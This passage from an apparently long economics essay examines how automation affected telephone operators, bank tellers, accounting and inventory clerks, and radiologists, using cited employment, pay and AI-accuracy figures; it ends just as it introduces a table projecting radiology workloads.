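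Feigenbaum and Gross think the extra office jobs most likely arose because employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for instance, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Dial telephones probably did not create the jobs directly. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and they find no growth in young women's other jobs at telephone companies.

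That explanation is plausible for secretaries, but the researchers found no similar pattern for restaurant work, which absorbed more of the young women. Women might instead have crowded into restaurant jobs and pushed down pay there. The 1940 census, the first to record wages, shows no clear fall in pay in cities that had switched, but its data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

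The Depression makes the comparison harder because some cities suffered much more than others. Comparing cities with and without dial telephones removes only its average effect. In the worst-hit cities, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing also did worse, probably because factories there mainly hired men. Later cohorts could avoid the harm only if other employers were hiring people like them. Young white women had a wider choice of jobs than many other women, so another group might have fared worse even in good years.

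### Why cheaper calls did not save the job

In Bessen's formula, a better machine adds jobs if it lowers the price and sales rise enough. But dial service often raised the price. Regulators set AT&T's rates to allow a return on its invested capital, and local telephone companies often cited the cost of the new equipment when they asked to raise rates. Feigenbaum and Gross found newspaper reports of such increases from Kansas to Georgia.

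A price cut would not have saved the local operators' jobs, even if it had led people to make more calls, because dialled calls needed no operator. Growth in calling could create work only on the calls that operators still connected. It did so for decades, but that work went mainly to experienced operators, and after the late 1940s more advanced switching equipment began to take it over too.

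## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

A withdrawal from a cash machine needs no bank teller, just as a dialled call needed no local operator. Yet the number of tellers held steady or grew for about forty years after the first American cash machine opened in 1969. Since around 2010, the number of full-time tellers has fallen by 45 per cent. Economists and politicians often tell the story of tellers and cash machines to reassure people about automation, but they usually leave out this decline.

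### Fewer tellers in each branch, but more branches

Banks had a strong reason to install cash machines. A transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (David Oks, 2026). Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000. The number of tellers also rose over those years, from 500,000 to 527,000, as the economics blog Econlife (2015) reports alongside a chart by James Bessen.

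Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains how both numbers could rise. In 1988 the average urban branch needed 20 tellers, and by 2004 it needed 13. Branches therefore became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Multiplying the two changes gives the effect on urban teller jobs:

(13 / 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93.

A group of 100 branches with 2,000 tellers would have become 143 branches with 1,859 tellers, a loss of 7 per cent. If the number of branches had stayed the same, the machines would have reduced the number of tellers by 35 per cent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 per cent to keep every job.

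So Bessen's figures don't show that cash machines created teller jobs. Even if the machines led to every new branch, urban banks still ended up with slightly fewer tellers. The small national increase must have come from elsewhere, such as branches outside the cities, or from errors in the estimates. In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen puts the starting number at 21 tellers instead of 20, which raises the loss to more than 11 per cent. *Moths to the Flame* says that American banks shed almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, which is hard to reconcile with Bessen's chart.

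Opening more branches can also reduce the number of tellers per branch. If a bank with 26 tellers in one branch opens a second nearby and splits its staff equally, each branch has 13 tellers, without any machine. Some of the fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch may have happened this way, in which case the machines saved less labour than they would have if they had caused the whole fall.

### Deregulation and the new branches

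Banks were also gaining the legal right to open more branches. In 1975 only 14 states let a bank open branches anywhere in the state, and by 1990 all but three did, according to Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*. The Riegle-Neal Act, which took effect in June 1997, let banks set up branches across the country. Bessen accepts that deregulation contributed to the growth in branches, but thinks banks also wanted them for marketing.

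National totals cannot separate the two causes because the law changed while the cash machines were spreading. As a rough calculation, suppose that deregulation and cheaper staffing each multiplied the number of urban branches by 1.2, which together gives about the observed growth. The machines' own effect on teller jobs would then be 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78, a loss of 22 per cent, and deregulation would have offset most of it. The two causes may also have depended on each other, since deregulation alone does not make a branch with 20 tellers profitable in a small suburb.

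David Autor also mentions deregulation in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) and warns against treating tellers as a typical case. By his figures, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The labour force grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of American workers.

### From counting cash to selling

Bessen's second explanation is that once machines handed out cash, banks came to value tellers who could get to know customers, especially small-business owners, and interest them in more profitable services. Autor describes tellers as changing from checkout clerks into salespeople who sold credit cards, loans and investments. The ABA Banking Journal (2018) described "universal bankers", who handle cash and also open accounts. One banker complained in the journal that few candidates could count money accurately, prevent fraud, follow the regulations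 and also hold a good conversation.

Research inside the branches suggests that the change was slower and less complete. In the 1990s Chip Hunter, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied 200 branches over two years. He told Wharton Magazine that branches did well when sales and teller work were separate jobs that suited different people. Salespeople earned incentives and needed to like money, while tellers needed to feel attached to their branch. Much of the new sales work may therefore have gone to people who had never been tellers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a teller today may recommend a loan but refers interested customers to someone else.

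Hunter's account also gives some evidence about what happened to existing employees, whom the national counts do not track. Building a branch around sales often meant excluding employees who preferred the old kind of banking. Those who stayed found it harder to rise from the counter to senior management, which earlier tellers had sometimes done.

### The fall after 2010

The longest recent series comes from a government survey of households and counts only full-time tellers. These are selected years from *Employed full time*, a table in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

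| Year | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 274,000 |
| 2007 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 283,000 |
| 2015 | 264,000 |
| 2019 | 241,000 |
| 2021 | 173,000 |
| 2023 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 183,000 |

When Bessen and Autor published their accounts in 2015, full-time teller employment had already dropped by a fifth from its 2010 level. Autor's comparison ended in 2010, close to the peak. The recent rise from 163,000 to 183,000 also calls for caution, because estimates from a survey of this kind can change a lot from year to year. The survey showed a gain of 31,000 tellers in 2018 that did not last.

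The starting date matters as well. Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times that America has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks, relying on the full-time series, replies that it has far fewer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs of all kinds in 2025, and *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026) puts the number in 1970 at just under 300,000. Vance is narrowly right on those figures, although the comparison leaves out a rise to about 600,000 and the fall that followed. The bureau expects another 13 per cent of the jobs to disappear by 2035.

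### Automating the task or emptying the branch

Oks argues that the cash machine and the smartphone affected tellers differently. The cash machine took over a task inside the branch, but customers still came in, so banks still needed tellers to deal with them and could give those tellers other useful work. Mobile banking let customers check a balance, make a payment or deposit a cheque without visiting a branch. Once customers stopped coming in, the teller's remaining tasks lost their purpose, including the sales work that had seemed safe from machines.

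*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond) shows that the number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Banks closed more branches than they opened in every year from 2010, and they closed more than 4,000 in 2020 alone.

However, the number of tellers fell faster than the number of branches. From 2010 to 2023 the country lost about 22 per cent of its branches and 51 per cent of its full-time tellers. If the branches that closed were of average size, they account for less than half of that loss. Autor's figure for 2010 and the bureau's for 2025, which include part-time staff, imply a fall of about 38 per cent, of which closures would explain a little over half. Either way, many of the jobs disappeared from branches that are still open. Smartphones could have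 caused this too, since people who bank by phone seldom queue at a counter. In those branches the phone, like the cash machine, left less work for each teller. But this time banks did not open more branches, because fewer customers wanted one.

The tellers' decline also differs from the inverted U in cotton, because bank customers found a substitute for the branch rather than having all the branch services they wanted.

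Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022) provide the best causal evidence that mobile banking led banks to close branches, in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which made banking by phone practical, reached American counties at different times, partly because frequent lightning made the equipment costly to maintain in some of them. Lightning should not otherwise affect a bank's plans, so they used it to isolate the network's effect. After 3G covered a whole county, the number of branches there fell by 1.4 per cent. Banks that relied least on branches cut theirs by 4 per cent, and closures were more than twice as common in counties with younger populations.

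The effect is in the direction Oks predicts, but 1.4 per cent is tiny beside a national fall of 22 per cent. The method probably misses a good deal of mobile banking's effect. It compares counties with and without coverage, so it cannot detect a bank closing branches everywhere because its customers as a whole have moved to the app. Phones also improved greatly after 3G.

### Other explanations for the decline

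The financial crisis of 2008 may have contributed to the decline in tellers. Oks dismisses it because there were nearly as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007, but the sharpest early drop, 15 per cent in one year, came in 2011, when mobile banking was still new and many banks were still weak. In *The demise of branch banking*, Keil and Ongena (2024) examined 26 years of branch records and found that a bank with many bad loans was about 30 per cent more likely to close a given branch than a bank with few. They conclude that weakness helps explain when particular banks closed branches. It does not explain why the decline continued long after the banks had recovered.

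Mergers had a larger effect on individual branches. A branch was 215 per cent more likely to close if its owner had recently merged with a bank whose network overlapped. But Narayanan and colleagues point out in their fuller study, *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), that American banks had been merging for decades while the number of branches grew. Large banks mostly used those earlier mergers to expand into new places. Something must have changed around 2010 to make banks want fewer branches, and mergers then gave them an easy way to choose which to close.

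One finding by Keil and Ongena goes against Oks more directly. They counted references to technology in banks' annual reports and found that branch closures correlated more strongly with references to technology for processing information inside the bank than with references to customer services such as online banking. This is only a correlation, and such references are a crude measure of what customers do with their phones. Narayanan and colleagues compare branches of the same bank in the same year, which removes the effect of the bank's overall health and investment in technology. They find more closures where residents are better educated and own more shares. Such people are more likely to bank digitally and to move their savings when another bank offers a better rate, which makes them less profitable customers.

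Low interest rates after the crisis may also have contributed. A bank profits from deposits by paying savers less than the market rate, which is hard to do when that rate is close to zero. But closures outnumbered openings in 2022 and 2023, even after rates had risen.

Finally, some people no longer counted as tellers may still work at banks under other job titles. If a bank retrains a teller as a universal banker, a survey may record that person under another occupation. Nobody has a good count of such cases. They are unlikely to explain most of the fall, because Bank of America's total staff also shrank, from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, by Oks's figures.

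Mobile banking is still probably the main cause, though mergers and, at first, the crisis contributed. Oks argues more generally that automating tasks rarely displaces workers, that replacing the whole arrangement around them does, and that AI will therefore displace few people until firms reorganise around it. This rule is harder to accept, because dial telephones displaced local operators even though the rest of the telephone service changed little. Cash machines didn't displace tellers in the same way because bank customers still needed a person for other things, while local telephone callers mostly did not.

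### Was it ever a skilled job?

Tellers needed little expertise. Oks describes the traditional requirement as a high-school diploma and about a month of training in counting cash, processing cheques and balancing the day's accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists a diploma and short on-the-job training. In 2024, tellers who had stopped at high school or left college without a degree outnumbered those with degrees by more than four to one, according to Data USA.

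Tellers earn less than the typical worker, but the gap narrowed between 2020 and 2025 as their numbers fell. In 2020 the median teller earned $32,620, or 78 per cent of the $41,950 median for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2025 the median teller earned $43,030, or 84 per cent of the overall median of $50,980. This fits Autor and Thompson's finding about occupations that lose their simpler tasks, but it could also reflect the general shortage of low-paid workers after the pandemic.

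A newcomer could learn a teller's job in weeks, so even the best years for teller employment are weak evidence that a machine can increase the number of workers with a skill that takes as long to learn as a shoemaker's.

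## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks after the computer

Computers took over routine tasks from many American office workers besides bank tellers. They came to do much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but with opposite results for the two occupations. The table shows Autor and Thompson's estimates, with average hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
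|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more an hour than accounting clerks. By 2018 they earned about a third less, but there were more of them.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the work that computers could not do. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables. Once software did most of this, the clerks mainly solved problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks used to compute prices, compile stock lists and check goods against specifications. Without those tasks, they mostly counted, shelved and weighed the goods, which almost any adult can do.

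### Who can do the remaining work

The model behind this explanation ranks workers and tasks on one scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise e can do every task up to e and none above it. An occupation φ consists of expert tasks from 0 up to φ, plus generic tasks that anyone can do, such as greeting customers. Machines can do the expert tasks from 0 up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. Each worker must do everything in the occupation that machines do not.

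If I is below φ, the hardest task still needs a person, so only workers with e ≥ φ can enter. If I reaches φ, only generic tasks remain and anyone can enter. Because the model spreads workers evenly along the scale, the share who qualify is

1 − φ while I < φ, and 1 once I ≥ φ.

With the settings that Autor and Thompson use for their charts, half of the tasks in an occupation at φ = 0.6 are expert and half are generic.

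| Machines can do expert tasks up to | Share of the occupation's tasks automated | Share of all workers who can do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% |

Between the first row and the second, machines take over some of the easier expert tasks. Workers spend more time on the harder ones and produce more, while the number of people who can compete with them stays the same, so their pay rises. In the third row, machines take over the last expert task. Newcomers enter, and pay drops to the level of other jobs that require no expertise. The number of workers jumps, then slowly declines as further automation draws people to occupations that opened up more recently.

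The model explains the change in inventory clerks better than the change in accounting clerks. In the model, when a machine takes only easy tasks, the number of workers in the occupation stays constant, falling only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. But the United States lost about half a million accounting clerks, so something else must have happened too. New tasks may have made the job harder to enter, or employers may have needed fewer clerks.

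### Finding the tasks that disappeared

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Because the two sets rarely describe a task in the same words, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how close two embeddings had to be to count as a match. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no match in 1977.

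Their expertise scores, which depend on how rare a task's words are, come from a 1995 guide to the vocabulary of American school and college texts. The guide's index is

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4),

where U is how often a word occurs per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. A rare word that appears mostly in one subject, such as "elasticity", suggests more expertise than a rare word that appears in many, such as "pernicious". "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5. Since ten points correspond to a factor of ten, "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that rarer words score higher, and average the words in each task.

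The tasks that file clerks lost, such as punching data onto cards, made up 13 per cent of the 1977 list. They scored well below the rest, so losing them raised the occupation's average expertise score by 0.23 standard deviations. (For comparison, electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders.) But file clerks also gained the task of entering data into computers, which scored low enough to reduce the average by 0.28. Overall, the job became very slightly less expert.

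This example also shows a weakness of the method. Punching data onto cards and typing it into a computer are arguably the same task with different equipment, but the method counts one as removed and the other as added.

### Results across 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared the changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment from 1980 to 2018. They estimated the effects of expertise and the number of tasks, holding one constant while estimating the other. They measured all changes relative to other occupations in the same broad group, such as clerical work or transport.

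| Change in the occupation | Pay | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | up 1.8% | down 5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | up 3.3% | up 14% |

Extra tasks thus act like a rise in demand for the occupation's work, while extra expertise acts like a fall in the supply of people who can do it. The estimated effect of expertise on employment is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range for the same rise in expertise that runs from a fall of about 1 per cent to one of about 9 per cent.

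Changes in expertise also leave most of what happened unexplained. On their own, they account for about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth. Average expertise in clerical occupations rose by about 0.12 standard deviations over the period. If it rose by the same amount for accounting clerks, the estimates in the table imply that their number would fall by 6 per cent, but it actually fell by 31 per cent. Their own score may have risen by more than the average, but only a rise about six times as large would explain the whole decline.

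These correlations do not establish that automation caused the changes. Employers might, for example, give a shrinking occupation's simpler tasks to other workers. Autor and Thompson therefore made a second set of predictions using only the 1977 descriptions. They used a language model to classify the tasks as routine, manual or abstract, and agreed with its classification for 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Two-thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its 1977 routine tasks.

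As the model predicts, relative pay rose in occupations where losing the routine tasks would leave more expert work, and fell in those where it would leave less. The result for employment is much weaker. Across all 300 occupations in this test, the estimated effect on the number of workers is close to zero. It becomes ten times as large, and statistically clear, only when the researchers leave out telephone operators and three groups of machine operators, whose numbers had collapsed.

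Autor and Thompson explain that these four occupations break the model's assumption that some tasks always remain for people. Excluding them is a reasonable way to find out where the model works, but a forecaster would not know in advance which occupations to exclude. The test also omits bank tellers, typists and mail carriers. The language model classed all their 1977 tasks as routine, so no tasks would remain to score. The evidence that automating easy tasks reduces employment therefore excludes some of the occupations most at risk of job losses.

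### What rare words can miss

Some of the measure's errors matter more when comparing jobs over time than when comparing occupations in one year. The word guide dates from 1995, so internet vocabulary counts as rare. For online merchants, deciding where to list products "to maximize exposure to online traffic" scores 4.92 standard deviations above the average. An acupuncturist's task of applying moxibustion, a treatment that burns a herb near the skin, gets the same score, though few shopkeepers in 2018 would have found the two tasks equally obscure.

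This problem probably makes some new tasks look more expert than they are. It affects removed tasks less, whose 1977 descriptions use older language. That is somewhat reassuring about the employment result, because most of the evidence for it comes from removed tasks. The estimated effect of added tasks on employment is small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The measure also works badly for managers. Among managerial occupations, those with higher scores tend to pay less, apparently because official descriptions of senior jobs use vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

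A more basic problem is that the model depends on the hardest task in an occupation, while the data measure the average difficulty of its tasks. Suppose an accounting clerk has nine easy tasks and one hard one. If software takes over five of the easy tasks, the average difficulty rises a lot, but a newcomer still needs the same training. The average may be a fair guide to how a clerk spends the day, and so to productivity and pay, but it is a poorer guide to how many people could do the job.

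Job advertisements show more directly what employers wanted. Forsythe (2019) studied more than eight million of them from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When firms adopted new software, their advertisements for office support jobs asked for more skill and included more tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. This supports the idea that the clerks' remaining work became harder. But an advertisement shows only what an employer asks for, and employers could ask for more in the years after the financial crisis, when many people were looking for work.

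### Were clerks scarce, or did firms need fewer?

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms already had nearly all the bookkeeping they wanted. A firm needs to record each sale only once, so if software lets a clerk record twice as many sales, the firm is unlikely to want twice as many records. The expertise model rules out such inelastic demand by assuming that demand is elastic in every occupation.

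Firms would have struggled to fill vacancies if the job had become too hard for most applicants, but would simply have hired fewer people if they had enough bookkeeping. A shortage of qualified applicants seems unlikely to be the main cause, given the entry requirements. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, most employers prefer some college courses, but others accept a high-school diploma, and clerks learn part of the work on the job. The bureau expects employment to fall by another 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034 because the same amount of work will require fewer employees.

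Pay is better evidence for the expertise explanation, since a fall in demand alone would tend to reduce pay. Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent, but by Autor and Thompson's figures, average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the clerks gained only about 10 per cent relative to the average worker. In 1998, 93 per cent of accounting clerks were women, and the clerks' pay rose about as much as women's average pay, which increased by about 40 per cent. However, part of the rise in women's average pay came from women moving into better-paid occupations, and accounting clerks did much better than clerical workers as a whole, whose pay rose by about 16 per cent.

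Average pay can also rise if firms let their least experienced clerks go, even if every remaining clerk earns the same as before. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from higher pay for the same people, but their data were not precise enough.

The number of accounting clerks probably fell mainly because demand was limited. More demanding work helps explain why the remaining clerks did better than other office workers.

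### Did the number of inventory clerks really triple?

The growth in inventory clerks may partly reflect how the jobs were classified. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin* counted only 452,000 stock and inventory clerks in 1998. That is fewer than Autor and Thompson's estimate for 1980, so the growth to 1.48 million would have had to come in the following twenty years.

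During those years, the government changed how it classifies jobs, first in the 2000 census and then in its household survey in 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* says the survey's new categories created "a complete break in comparability". Researchers who want a longer series must match each new category to an old one, which puts some people in the wrong category. For example, the old system would have put 65 per cent of casino managers with restaurant and hotel managers and 35 per cent with managers of service organisations. IPUMS, a project that makes census records comparable over time, puts them all with restaurant and hotel managers.

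Autor and Thompson use a set of matched occupations to limit such errors, but matching cannot remove them entirely. If the later category for stock clerks includes people who stack shelves in shops, and the earlier one mostly left them out, the number of clerks would rise and their average pay would fall even if no clerk's job had changed. The expertise model predicts the same pattern, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of it is due to the change in categories. Warehouses and large shops may also have hired more stock clerks because they were handling more goods, which would have raised employment regardless of any change in the skill the job required.

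Most of the decline in accounting clerks seems to have come after 1998. The official count for that year was 1.73 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks, slightly more than Autor and Thompson's figure for 1980, though the two numbers come from different surveys. By 1998, office computers had been common for more than a decade.

### Spreadsheets and the accountants

The best-known story about computers and bookkeeping is about the spreadsheet, which holds figures and formulas in a grid and recalculates every result when someone changes a number. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, had its first full year on sale in 1980. According to figures from the American podcast Planet Money, repeated in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the United States now has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 but 600,000 more accountants.

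The usual explanation is that cheaper calculation gave accountants more to do. In a radio story carried by WFAE (2015), an accountant named Sneider said clients began to play the "what-if game", asking what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Answering one such question on paper could mean redoing a whole set of accounts, so few clients would have paid for many answers.

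The same machine can affect bookkeeping and forecasting differently because a business needs only one set of books but can use many forecasts. But cheaper forecasts do not automatically create jobs. If a forecast used to take an accountant ten hours and now takes two, clients must order five times as many to keep the same number of accountants busy. Accountants must also still have work to do on each forecast, such as deciding which costs would change and whether the answer makes sense.

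Official figures confirm that the number of accountants grew, at least in the 1990s. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* sorts occupations from both years into the same categories, which avoids the problem with the inventory clerk figures.

| Group | 1990 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,488,000 | 1,763,000 | up 18% |
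| Financial analysts | 32,000 | 62,000 | up 93% |
| Management analysts | 285,000 | 556,000 | up 95% |
| All management and professional occupations | 35.5 million | 44.7 million | up 26% |
| Whole civilian labour force | 123.5 million | 137.7 million | up 11% |

If the number of accountants had grown only as fast as the labour force, there would have been about 1.66 million in 2000. The actual number was about 103,000 higher, out of a total increase of 274,000. Spreadsheets may account for some of that difference, but so may other causes, including new tax rules and the growth of finance. The number of accountants also grew more slowly than the number of management and professional workers in general, so it is hard to see a special effect of spreadsheets.

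Spreadsheets could have had a larger effect than the calculation suggests. They saved accountants a lot of time, and the profession might have shrunk if clients had not asked more questions. The figures also leave out the 1980s, when spreadsheets first spread. Some of the people who spent their days on forecasts were financial analysts or management analysts, who advise firms on how to run their business, rather than accountants. Both groups nearly doubled in number, although they too had other reasons to grow.

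Planet Money's figure of 600,000 more accountants covers a longer period, but it compares years before and after the change in classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* gives 1.58 million jobs in 2024, fewer than the census found in 2000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the bureau counts jobs that people hold, while the census table covers the whole labour force, including the unemployed. The bureau's figure for bookkeeping and accounting clerks in 2024 is 1.61 million jobs, far above Autor and Thompson's 1.11 million workers for 2018. Such a large difference probably reflects the method of counting rather than a sudden recovery.

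Accountancy is still a better example than bank telling of a skilled occupation that grew while computers took over part of its work. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, and they kept the hard part of the job. We can't tell from the figures how many of the new accountants would have found work without the spreadsheet.

### Could the clerks become accountants?

An accounting clerk who lost work to software could not simply take one of the new accounting jobs. Clerks usually need no degree, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some become accountants, but only with experience and further education. In 2024 the median clerk earned $49,210 and the median accountant $81,680. The two occupations also differed in their share of women, who in 1998 held 58 per cent of accounting and auditing jobs and 93 per cent of clerks' jobs.

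The clerks had more time to adjust than telephone operators, whose exchange could switch to dialling overnight. Even if the whole fall to 1.11 million came after 1998, the occupation shrank by only about 2 per cent a year. The bureau expects about 170,000 openings a year over the coming decade as people retire or change occupation, equal to about a tenth of the jobs. If turnover was similar in the past, firms could have reduced the number of clerks mostly by not replacing those who left. Some firms surely also dismissed clerks, but the national totals do not show how many, or what work those clerks found.

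## Radiologists, translators and call-centre agents

The effect of office software on accounting clerks took decades to become clear. AI has been common at work for only a few years, but radiologists, translators and call-centre agents were among the first workers people expected it to replace, so these occupations have a longer record than most. Radiologists are now better paid and harder to hire than they were ten years ago. American translators are losing jobs and falling behind on pay, while call-centre work is shrinking slowly worldwide but growing in the Philippines.

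### Hinton's forecast

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in the ten years since that prediction. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been advertised for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in Works in Progress in 2025,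 Mousa gives an average of $520,000, which is 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real gain was about a tenth.

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of how many hospitals want, because training takes years and even in 2025, a record year, American programmes offered only 1,208 places. Delays in reading scans are a better measure. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, the average time between a scan and its reading rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* puts the increase by 2024 at 177 per cent, which would make the average wait about six hours.

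In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that the forecast had been purely about image analysis. That narrower claim has held up better.

### How well AI reads scans

When Mousa wrote, an AI model for radiology usually did one task on one type of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 models, but together they covered only a small part of what radiologists see. A model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data it was not trained on.

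Newer evidence weakens both points. In September 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou published DAMO RADAR, a single model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. Its average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000 examinations, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports an average of about 0.895 at eight other hospitals, where researchers could test between 68 and 136 of the conditions.

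On scans from 300 patients, the model outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior. In ordinary practice radiologists also know the patient's symptoms, history and test results, so this comparison probably understates what they can do. When radiologists worked with the model, their sensitivity, the share of disease they caught, rose by about 10 per cent, and they spent 30.7 per cent less time on each case. *Astra* (2026), a study of a model that drafts CT reports, found a similar reduction in time of 29.6 per cent on chest scans.

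AI has done worse on other tests. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of deliberately difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent and the best general-purpose model 30 per cent. In the second edition, which had 200 new cases, the best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But participants also had to rate their confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A hospital that wants a machine to handle the easy scans alone needs it to recognise the hard ones, and the models were worse at this than at diagnosis.

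Writing a full report is harder than spotting a disease. *RadMatch* (2026) compares AI-written reports with radiologists' findings. On one set of mostly normal chest X-rays, the best models made 0.37 significant errors per report. On CT, models did worse than a fixed template in 38 of 41 tests because they added more false findings than they caught real ones. Specialised training may help. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies that wrote better reports than other leading models, though those comparisons did not include radiologists.

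Good results in a test can also disappear in a clinic. In the 1990s, trials suggested that software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) helped doctors find more cancer. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics that adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Mousa suggests that doctors relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group without them found 68 per cent. DAMO RADAR is far more capable, but its time savings were also measured in a reading test.

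### Why hospitals still want more radiologists

Mousa gives three main explanations for the shortage: demand for scans grows when reading gets faster, radiologists do much besides reading scans, and regulators and insurers insist on a doctor. The evidence for each has changed since 2025.

Demand for scans has risen before when radiologists could read them faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive with X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and Mousa reports no layoffs. Unlike Bessen's cotton buyers, insured patients rarely see the price, but their waiting times fell. The typical time for an X-ray report for a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours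 to 38. Scanners also became faster in the same years, so digital images don't explain the whole increase in scans.

Economists and radiologists disagree about what has happened since. In April 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler argued that lower use of scans had helped to limit the shortage, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. The main study he cited on scan use ends in 2016. Researchers reply in the Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) that CT and MRI use has risen substantially since then and that radiologists' workload has reached record levels. The institute is the research arm of the radiologists' professional body, which benefits from talk of a shortage. But its data are newer, and longer waits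 are hard to explain if there were fewer scans and more radiologists.

Growing demand may not protect every job in future. Morton reports in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* that Curtis Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford University project that AI will cut the hours of radiologists' work by 33 per cent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. They expect growth in scans to more than make up for this, and note that the number of CT and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade. A doubling in ten years is a rise of about 41 per cent in five. The table applies that growth to their estimates.

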